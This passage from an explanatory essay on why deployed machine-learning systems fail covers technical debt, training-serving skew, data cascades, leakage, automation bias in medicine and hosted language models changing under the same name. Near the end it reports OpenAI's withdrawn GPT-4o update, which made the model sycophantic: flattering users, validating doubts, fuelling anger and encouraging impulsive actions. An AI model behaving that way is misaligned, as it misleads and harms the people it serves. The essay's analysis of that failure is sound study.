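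Debt also builds up when someone uses a model's output without the modelling team's knowledge. Suppose a lender writes its default scores to a shared file, and the collections department starts sending a warning letter to every borrower with a score above 20%. The modelling team then discovers that its scores are half the true risk, so it doubles them and adjusts its own approval rule to match. The collections department keeps its threshold, so it now writes to everyone whose old score was above 10%, which may be far more people than it intended. With access controls on the file, the modelling team would have known who was using the scores.

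Models also depend on data that other teams control. Suppose one team supplies income figures that are 20% too low. The lending model has learned from past repayments to approve applicants with a recorded income above £24,000, which corresponds to a true income of £30,000. When the supplying team fixes its error, the model starts to approve applicants who earn between £24,000 and £30,000, whom it was meant to refuse. The supplying team has still improved its data by every measure it uses. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of such a source until someone has tested the new version, although frozen copies go out of date and cost money to maintain.

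Features that add little can do the same kind of damage. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers in the model to ease the transition. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products get worse.

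Sculley and colleagues trace part of the problem to how companies divide the work. When researchers develop a model in isolation, the engineers who run it can't easily inspect it, and they surround it with code that moves data in and out. These additions may make up 95% of the code in a mature system. Researchers are also tempted to add a feature for a tiny gain in accuracy, even when it makes the system much more complex. Sculley and colleagues recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same teams and rewarding people for deleting features as well as for raising accuracy.

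These mechanisms are believable because most of them follow from how the systems are connected. But the paper contains no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how often they cause failures. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure. They also warn that a team's speed is not evidence of low debt, since a team can move quickly by taking on more of it.

### Training-serving skew

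Developers often use two separate programs to compute a model's features, one for stored training records and one for live requests. Training-serving skew occurs when the two programs compute different features from the same raw record. Developers measure test loss on features from the training program, but the deployed model receives features from the live one. The model can therefore do badly in use even when live records come from the same distribution as the training records.

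ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a feature that counts clicks so far, but over different lengths of time in training and in use. Suppose a video site uses this count to choose videos for its front page. For the training data, an analyst computes it from each day's complete log, so a video that gets 50 clicks an hour has a count of 1,200. The model learns that videos with at least 1,000 clicks are worth showing. It scores well on the test set, which the analyst made with the same program.

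An engineer on another team then writes the live version, which looks up the number of clicks at the time of the request. The same video now has a count of 300 at six in the morning and doesn't reach 1,000 until eight in the evening, so the model treats a popular video as an unpopular one for 20 hours of the day.

Viewers' tastes haven't changed, and retraining on the next day's log would reproduce the fault. But someone who compared the live counts with the training counts would find the live ones lower, and might conclude that people were losing interest in the site. The team could have avoided the problem by storing the values that the live program computes and training on those. Google's system similarly logs samples of live data and checks them against the training data.

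Teams sometimes introduce skew knowingly. Sculley and colleagues describe a feature that isn't available in the live system, so engineers have to use two substitutes for it. Skew can also affect which records the model sees. If a company trains tomorrow's model on a sample of today's data, a bug in the sampling program can make that sample unrepresentative.

Much of what looks like a change in the world may come from faults like these. Huyen attributes a large percentage of apparent data shifts to internal errors, such as wrongly filled-in missing values or the wrong version of a model. The chief technology officer of a monitoring company told Huyen he estimated that human errors caused 80% of the drift his service detected. This figure deserves little weight because it is one vendor's guess about his own customers, with no published data behind it. Internal errors and real changes are hard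 to tell apart when explaining a failure, because a bug and a recession can both make live inputs differ from training inputs.

Benchmarks such as WILDS don't measure this kind of loss, because researchers process the old and new cases with the same code. A company's model could therefore lose more accuracy than models do on a benchmark, even if the data shifted by the same amount.

### Data cascades

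The problems so far arise in handling existing data, but others start earlier, when people collect and label it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. They define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". These cascades typically began before anyone built a model and became visible during development or after deployment. The slowest took two to three years to appear.

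One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After deployment, patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team learned from the patrollers that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. A held-out test couldn't have shown this, because the test cases would have come from the same incomplete records. By the time the team found out, the predictions risked sending scarce patrols to the wrong places and leaving other areas open to poachers.

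Wrong labels can make a test score misleading. An engineer working on insurance told the researchers that 10 to 15% of past decisions on claims were inaccurate. Suppose the figure is 10%, and an insurer trains models on some of those decisions and tests them on others. A model that matches every past decision would score 100% but get 90% of claims right, while a model that gets every claim right would score 90%. The insurer would choose the worse model, and a larger test set would make it more confident in that choice.

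Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades by what set them off. Some people reported several kinds, so the rows of the table overlap.

| What set off the cascade | All (53 people) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
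| Conflicting rewards | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The most common kind often began with training data that were too clean. For example, teams trained eye-disease models on spotless images, and small specks of dust on the live images then caused the models to fail. Wind and rain moved the cameras that another team used to detect traffic violations. Although dust and weather are not organisational causes, a team can choose whether to collect training images in the conditions where the model will be used. A few interviewees had deliberately added noise to their data.

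Conflicting rewards arose mainly because the people who collected the data gained nothing from doing it well. Nurses, farmers and patrollers recorded data on top of their ordinary jobs, often without adequate extra pay. A community health worker in India said her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good her data were. In a wildlife project, field staff forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes. In a medical project, 25 to 30% of the recordings were too short to use because doctors didn't want to run the test for long enough.

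The developers also had incentives to favour models over data. They told the researchers that new models brought publications and jobs, while work on data was slow and hard to get credit for. Their courses had mostly used small, clean datasets, but 74% of the developers had to collect data from scratch. Clients were also reluctant to pay for good data. Because documentation was poor, one robotics team's collaborators changed the format of its medical data without understanding what the data were for, and the team lost four months of data.

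#### How common are they?

Of the 53 people, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and Sambasivan and colleagues call cascades pervasive. The share of projects with a cascade could be much lower. If each project had a 40% chance of a cascade and everyone had worked on five independent projects, 92% of people would have experienced at least one. The definition is also broad, covering everything from wasted effort to harm to patients.

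The researchers recruited people through professional networks, developer communities and personal contacts rather than aiming for a random sample, so the study can't establish how many AI projects these chains of events affect. The accounts are all self-reported, but they are good evidence that such chains happen, and are detailed enough to show how an earlier step could have prevented them. The interviews date from mid-2020, before many developers began building on large pretrained models, which may have reduced the need for new data in some fields.

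### Leakage

Leakage happens when training or testing uses information that won't be available once the model is deployed. A shortcut, such as the metal token on an X-ray, is still present after deployment, though it may no longer predict the disease. Leakage makes the test score wrong from the start, so the model can perform worse than expected even if nothing in the world changes.

A common form of data leakage is a feature that records a consequence of the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients have an infection, and doctors have given antibiotics to 80 of those 100 and to nobody else. A model that flags everyone on antibiotics identifies 80 of the infections with no false alarms. But the hospital wants a warning before doctors recognise the infection. At that point nobody is on antibiotics, so the model identifies none.

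Duplicates shared between the training and test data also inflate test scores. If a model is right on 70% of new cases, but 30% of the test cases are ones it memorised in training, it will score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. Putting different images of one patient in both the training and test data has the same effect, usually to a lesser degree.

The least obvious form of data leakage is selecting measurements before setting aside the test data. Suppose a researcher has 200 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that have nothing to do with the illness. Each measurement matches the diagnosis for about 50% of the patients, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 10,000 will match about 64% by luck. If the researcher picks that measurement using all 200 patients and only then splits them into a training half and a test half, it will also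 match about 64% of the test half on average, even though it would match only about 50% of new patients.

If she splits the patients first and picks the best measurement on the training half, it will match about 69% of that half but only 50% of the test half, and 50% is the correct answer. The two procedures differ only in when she splits the patients.

Leakage is much more harmful than the reuse of test sets discussed earlier, which usually lowered accuracy by about a point. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

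A paper gets onto the list only after someone has looked for errors and reported them, so the list's growth doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. The count doesn't give a rate either, because the list omits papers that nobody checked. It also covers published science rather than deployed products. A company that launches a model with a leaked feature may discover the problem quickly if it measures results, but a scientific claim can stand for years because nobody has to use the model.

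Kapoor and Narayanan also repeated studies of civil war prediction in which complex models appeared to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. This comparison is stronger evidence than the count, because they kept the data and the question fixed and changed only the faulty practice.

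### Keeping models in service

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use about what they do after a model is built (*Operationalizing Machine Learning*, 2022). The engineers worked at companies ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000, on applications including self-driving vehicles, banking, advertising and chatbots.

The engineers put considerable effort into keeping several evaluation sets up to date, rather than relying on one fixed test set as textbooks often suggest. They did this partly to make sure the sets covered the groups of users they cared about. When data shifted, they preferred retraining on fresh data to using advanced methods designed to withstand shift. They chose retraining because it was simple, but the choice also fits the poor results of those advanced methods in WILDS and TableShift. They also kept old model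 versions to return to, took turns being on call, and added hand-written rules to block bad outputs.

Shankar and colleagues describe three partly conflicting needs: engineers want to try ideas quickly, catch errors before users see them, and keep a record of versions so that they can undo a change. For example, someone who fixes an urgent bug at night may not write down what she did, and the next person to change the system can break the fix without knowing it was there.

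*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper from the same project, reports from interviews that deployment needed more human supervision than the earlier work of cleaning and exploring data, although the researchers had expected it to need less. Teams had to repeatedly maintain models by hand, so a model's reliability depended on whether the company kept paying for its team, which the grocery company had not done.

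Two widely repeated statistics, that 90% of models never reach production and that 85% of AI projects fail to deliver value, are not usable evidence of how often deployed models fail. Shankar and colleagues treat both as anecdotal and call the first misguided. The engineers they interviewed found good models by trying many versions and discarding most of them. A team that tries 20 versions of a model and deploys the best two has left 90% of its models unused, but both deployed models may work well.

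Eighteen people, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, are too few to estimate how common any practice is. All of them also had models in service. Teams whose models failed and were withdrawn may have used the same practices, in which case the practices wouldn't explain why some models stayed in service and others didn't.

### What broke in one large pipeline

Incident records avoid some of the problems of interviews, because engineers write them close to the event. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the system being distributed across many computers that have to work together. Most outages were not specific to machine learning.

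Huyen counts 60 of the 96 outages, or 62.5%, as not specific to machine learning. Typical causes were scheduling errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), a Google engineer, summarises the same analysis in *Demystifying ML in Production*, describing 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". That leaves up to 70% that were not inherent to machine learning, compared with Huyen's 62.5%. Huyen and McGlohon may have classified some outages differently. Both summaries support the claim that most of the outages were not specific to machine learning, but neither figure should be quoted as exact.

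A failure that isn't specific to machine learning isn't necessarily organisational, since an overloaded server can fail in a well-run company. But some of the common causes McGlohon lists, such as releasing a change without validating it properly, are failures of practice, and ordinary software engineering has well-tested remedies for them. The line between ordinary and machine-learning failures is also blurred. Huyen points out that a server may crash for an ordinary reason but do so more often because machine learning needs so much computing power.

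A more serious limitation is that the records contain only outages that somebody noticed. A crashed server is obvious, but a model that has become slightly worse keeps producing answers. Underwood (2021) notes in *ML Outage Fable* that a model's quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often first to detect an incident. A moderate difference in detection would be enough that ordinary faults were no longer the majority. If Google's engineers noticed all 60 ordinary faults but only half of those specific to machine learning, the true number of the latter would be 72 instead of 36, and ordinary faults would make up only 45% of the total.

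The count also gives every outage the same weight, whether it was an hour without new predictions or a month of bad ones. The records come from a single pipeline at a company with unusually large systems and experienced engineers. A hospital that runs one purchased model on one server, by contrast, has few distributed systems that could fail. Huyen expects the share of ordinary software faults to fall as tools improve, which would leave a larger share of faults specific to machine learning.

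### Comparing organisations

None of these studies compares organisations that work differently to see whose models are more reliable, which would be the natural way to test an organisational explanation. Sculley and colleagues and Papasian and Underwood each draw on experience at one company. Shankar and colleagues spoke to engineers from many companies but did not measure how well their models performed.

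The regional figures from Sambasivan and colleagues come closest to a comparison. Eight of the 14 people in East and West Africa reported a cascade caused by conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. In random samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But these samples weren't random, and this is the largest of several differences in the table. The regions also differed in more than their incentives. Most of the American teams could start from satellite images, sensor records and public datasets, so they depended less on field workers to collect data.

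Leakage and training-serving skew are exceptions, because a company can measure how much harm they do without comparing itself with another company. For leakage, it can correct the analysis and run it again on the same data, as Kapoor and Narayanan did. For skew, an engineer can feed the same raw records through the training and serving code, compare the model's errors, and attribute the difference to the code.

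No one can rerun three years of neglected data collection, but a large firm could test a new practice, such as having outside experts review the data before training begins, by introducing it in randomly chosen projects. If serious data problems affect 40% of projects and the review halves that share, the firm would need about 80 projects with the review and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Sculley and colleagues mention mature systems with hundreds of models running at once, so some companies have enough models to try this. A single hospital has too few and would have to pool its results with other hospitals.

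## How people and institutions use a model's output

A model affects a patient or a borrower only when somebody acts on its output, and an accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases to diagnose. All could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language model GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

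The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −4 to 8 points, which leaves room for a modest benefit but not for anything like GPT-4's own lead. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other randomised trial that compared physicians with and without such a model on open-ended diagnosis. (A single reviewer chose the studies and may have missed some.)

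To use a model in decisions, people have to choose what it predicts, decide which scores should trigger action, fit its output into their daily work, and judge when to believe it. Any of these steps can go wrong without affecting the model's test score.

### What the model predicts

Organisations often have no records of what they care about, so they train a model on a substitute. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that selected American patients for extra care and used health spending as a stand-in for illness. They had data on 49,618 primary-care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and the rest white. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients.

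Suppose a hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and it spends $2,000 per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient then qualifies with five conditions, but a Black patient needs seven, even if the cost predictions are exactly right for both. Testing the model on held-out data can't reveal this disparity, because the labels there are costs too.

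Comparing the size of the groups wouldn't have exposed it either. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected for extra help, which could look like favourable treatment. In a simulation that allocated help by health instead of cost, their share of those selected rose to 46.5%. As Sánchez points out, nobody measured this figure after an actual correction.

### Which scores trigger action

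A model may give a patient a probability p of having a disease, but a doctor has to decide whether to act. Let B be the benefit of acting if the patient is ill, and C the harm of acting if she is healthy. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the benefit of finding a cancer is 19 times the harm of a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the predicted risk of cancer is above 5%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Two hospitals can therefore have good reason to use the same model with different thresholds. These thresholds are right only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

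The threshold often depends on how much work the staff can handle. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, while two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

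About 90% of the examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of the usual two, a cut of 45%, close to the 44% the trial measured. If the organisers had sent another tenth of the examinations to a second reader, the cut would have been 40%. The threshold for a second reading therefore determined almost all of the saving. The software's accuracy determined how many cancers were among the mammograms that only one person read.

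### Fitting into the working day

In 2020, Beede and colleagues published a study of eleven clinics in Thailand where nurses photographed patients' retinas and a deep-learning system checked the photographs for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for poor quality. Many clinics had no room nurses could darken properly. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the image was readable.

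Refusing to grade poor images protects a system's accuracy on the images it does grade. But if it grades 79% of images and is right about 95% of those, it gives a correct result for only 75% of all images, while a developer who tested it only on good images would report 95%.

The surrounding workflow can also make a model more useful. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres that combined software for detecting blocked arteries on brain scans with secure group messaging for staff. Among 243 treated patients, the combination shortened the time until doctors began removing the clot by about 11 minutes. The messaging may have contributed as much as the detection. The trial was designed to measure time saved, so it couldn't determine whether patients recovered better.

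### Relying on the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. To measure it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

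Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the model's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it does not measure how much harm this does in a clinic. The ratings had no consequences, and a real product would be wrong much less often. The inexperienced group's figures imply an overall accuracy of 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and 77% when 5% are wrong. This assumes that people follow a wrong suggestion equally often in both cases, but they may well trust a system more if it is rarely wrong.

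Readers can also miss things because a system does not flag them. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included a high number of AI errors, so Sánchez treats it only as an early signal.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with a language model's help. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The problem also extends to human advice. In a further experiment, wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians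 thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Sánchez suggests that how much AI helps people depends on how easily they can check its output. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot the software has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This idea is untested, but it fits most of these results. Dratsch's radiologists received a conclusion rather than a marked spot, and the British readers would have had to search the whole image to find what the AI had missed.

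#### Loss of skill

Doctors who get used to a model may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, after which it was active only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

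The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the adjustment didn't include workload. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors' heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. The true increase in colonoscopies was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were too rare to rule out a substantial drop in detection.

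A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
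|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is still possible.

Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after the software is removed. A hospital whose software breaks down for a day is more like the Polish centres.

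### Randomised trials

A randomised trial tests all of these steps together. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way. If their outcomes differ by more than would be expected by chance, the system, as people actually used it, caused the difference. To measure this effect, the researchers don't need to know how often doctors followed the model, or whether its predictions changed the outcomes they were meant to predict.

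MASAI, the largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening, clearly succeeded on most measures. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

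Finding more cancers at screening is most valuable if fewer then appear before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report the final results. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the plan, AI would be accepted as no worse than standard reading if the results ruled out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. AusDoc reported a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

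Screening caught 80.5% of all these cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Most of this difference came from additional cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening without AI. Treating them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. MASAI measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which shows that even a good trial can have a problem of target choice. Kristina Lång, its lead researcher, told The Straits Times (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*) that interval cancers serve as a substitute measure because mortality takes so long to evaluate.

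#### Why trials are difficult

Grote and colleagues recount that Genin and Grote argued in 2021 that trials of machine-learning models raise methodological problems that drug trials don't, and that these problems may undermine the results. Some of these problems appear in the screening and colonoscopy studies.

Detecting small differences in rare outcomes requires very large trials. If AI reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In November 2026, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* reported plans for a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years. That trial should give a much more precise estimate than MASAI but could still miss an effect of this size.

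Doctors also know whether they are using AI, unlike patients in a drug trial, who can't tell the drug from the placebo. If the same doctors treat both groups, the AI may affect how they treat the control group. Suppose they find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced. Once they are used to it, they find them in 30% of patients with AI and 22% without. A trial that starts then will show a benefit of eight percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only two points higher than it was before AI was introduced.

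A trial's result also applies only to one way of using one system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that MASAI took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers as before. A Korean study gave AI to radiologists who already read alone, and detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these two studies and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the three studies addressed different questions.

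Trials are also slow. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026. A hospital buying the software today may get a different version from the one tested.

### When is trust in a model justified?

Few institutions can run a trial of every model they use. Durán and colleagues propose another basis for trust, computational reliabilism. They hold that a person can be justified in trusting a model's output if the process behind it has a history of producing correct results, even if nobody can explain how the model works. Grote and colleagues list four safeguards meant to establish this: validation, robustness analysis, a record of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. For an X-ray model, this could mean good benchmark results, stable accuracy across hospitals, a history of use that meets radiology's standards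 of evidence, and the well-founded trust of radiologists.

Grote and colleagues object that the last two safeguards presuppose a well-ordered institution, with settled standards for what counts as good evidence. Models often disrupt those standards. For example, people disagree about how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's risk estimate. A court can't cite its record of using such estimates properly if people disagree about what proper use is.

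The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited predicted costs accurately, and by industry estimates, health systems applied algorithms of its kind to about 200 million Americans a year. An institution could have taken this as good validation and a long record of use. A defender of computational reliabilism could fairly reply that a record counts only if somebody has compared the results with what the institution wants, in this case care for the sickest patients. But the defender would then largely concede the objection, since only a fairly well-ordered institution makes such comparisons. The four safeguards are more convincing as a list of things to check than as a reason to trust a model already in use.

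In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque model's output. They argue that reliability alone can't justify acting on it when the decision has serious moral consequences. A model can't take account of relevant circumstances that its developers didn't anticipate, so they want human processes to surround it as a moral "wrapper". For example, a judge might hear the defendant before using a risk score. However, the experiments on automation bias show that people who review a model's output often follow its mistakes, so an institution also needs evidence that its human checks work.

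### Is the model to blame?

These are partly failures of use, in which the models did what they were built to do. More training data wouldn't have corrected an algorithm that predicted the wrong thing, and a radiologist can reject a bad suggestion. But developers often make the choices that cause trouble later, including what the model predicts, when it rejects an image and how its output appears on the screen. Changing one choice while keeping the rest fixed can show whether it matters. If darker rooms in the Thai clinics had greatly reduced the number of rejected images, the rooms would have been a cause. If the software could have accepted dimmer images without losing accuracy, its rejection rule would have been one too.

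Blaming failures on how people use a model also assumes that the model works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues warned that many deployed systems don't, and that debates about using AI responsibly often skip this question. Their examples include impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals by their faces, as well as engineering mistakes and exaggerated claims by sellers. Because they looked for failures, their cases don't show what share of all systems is defective. If nurses ignore a sepsis model whose alerts are mostly false, as those of one widely used model were, trusting it more would make their decisions worse. A hospital can test a model before staff use it by running it on the hospital's own patients without showing staff the output, as the Zurich researchers did before their trial of phone calls.

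## Language models and agents: when the supplier changes the model

Many applications send text to a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model at any time, so a customer's test result may apply to a model that the application no longer uses. By contrast, a hospital that tests an X-ray model on its own patients can keep the model unchanged and rely on the result for as long as its patients stay similar.

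Suppose a shop uses a hosted model to answer customers' emails. The shop doesn't know exactly what data the supplier trained the model on, so it can't compare its emails with the training distribution P or reweight old cases to match new ones. A complaint can also have many acceptable replies, so someone has to decide what counts as acceptable before the shop can calculate an error rate.

The same email can also get a different reply each time. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At a setting called temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable token, but its output can still vary. Rabanser and colleagues list several causes, including rounding and server load. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers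 in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost the same probability, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply.

The shop can still use a held-out test. If it collects 1,000 independent emails, gets one reply to each and has staff mark the replies, the Hoeffding margin is 4.3 percentage points, as for any other model. Getting ten replies to each email wouldn't produce 10,000 independent cases. But this margin applies only to the version the shop tested.

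### Different answers under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved on questions that require several pieces of knowledge, but both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code.

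One reply is that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not its capability. Capability is what a model can do with suitable instructions, and behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that answers "composite" every time scores 50%, even if it could find the right answers by checking possible divisors. An automatic test may also reject correct code because the model has put extra formatting around it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, which they consider a common factor behind many of the changes.

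The reply is a good objection to the conclusion that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but it matters less to a developer whose prompt worked in March and failed in June. She might be able to fix the problem by rewriting the prompt once she notices it.

Some differences between two tests are variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A 33-point fall in accuracy is far larger than that. The 2026 paper also describes a newer case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the API (the interface through which other software calls the model), and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper criticises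 such studies for not stating the resolution of their measurements, which makes it hard to interpret a finding that nothing changed.

If a supplier offers versions with fixed names, a developer can choose one to prevent the model from being replaced without notice, but only until the supplier retires that version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated its measurements on a larger set of tasks but covered only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

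### Suppliers' accounts of their own failures

#### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

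The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, where changing one part of a system alters the effect of the others.

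OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that training had rewarded, so if people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

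#### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes changes to products built around the models, mainly the coding agent Claude Code.

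| Change or fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025, fixed between 4 and 18 September | Worse answers |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler fault | From late August 2025, reversed from 4 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
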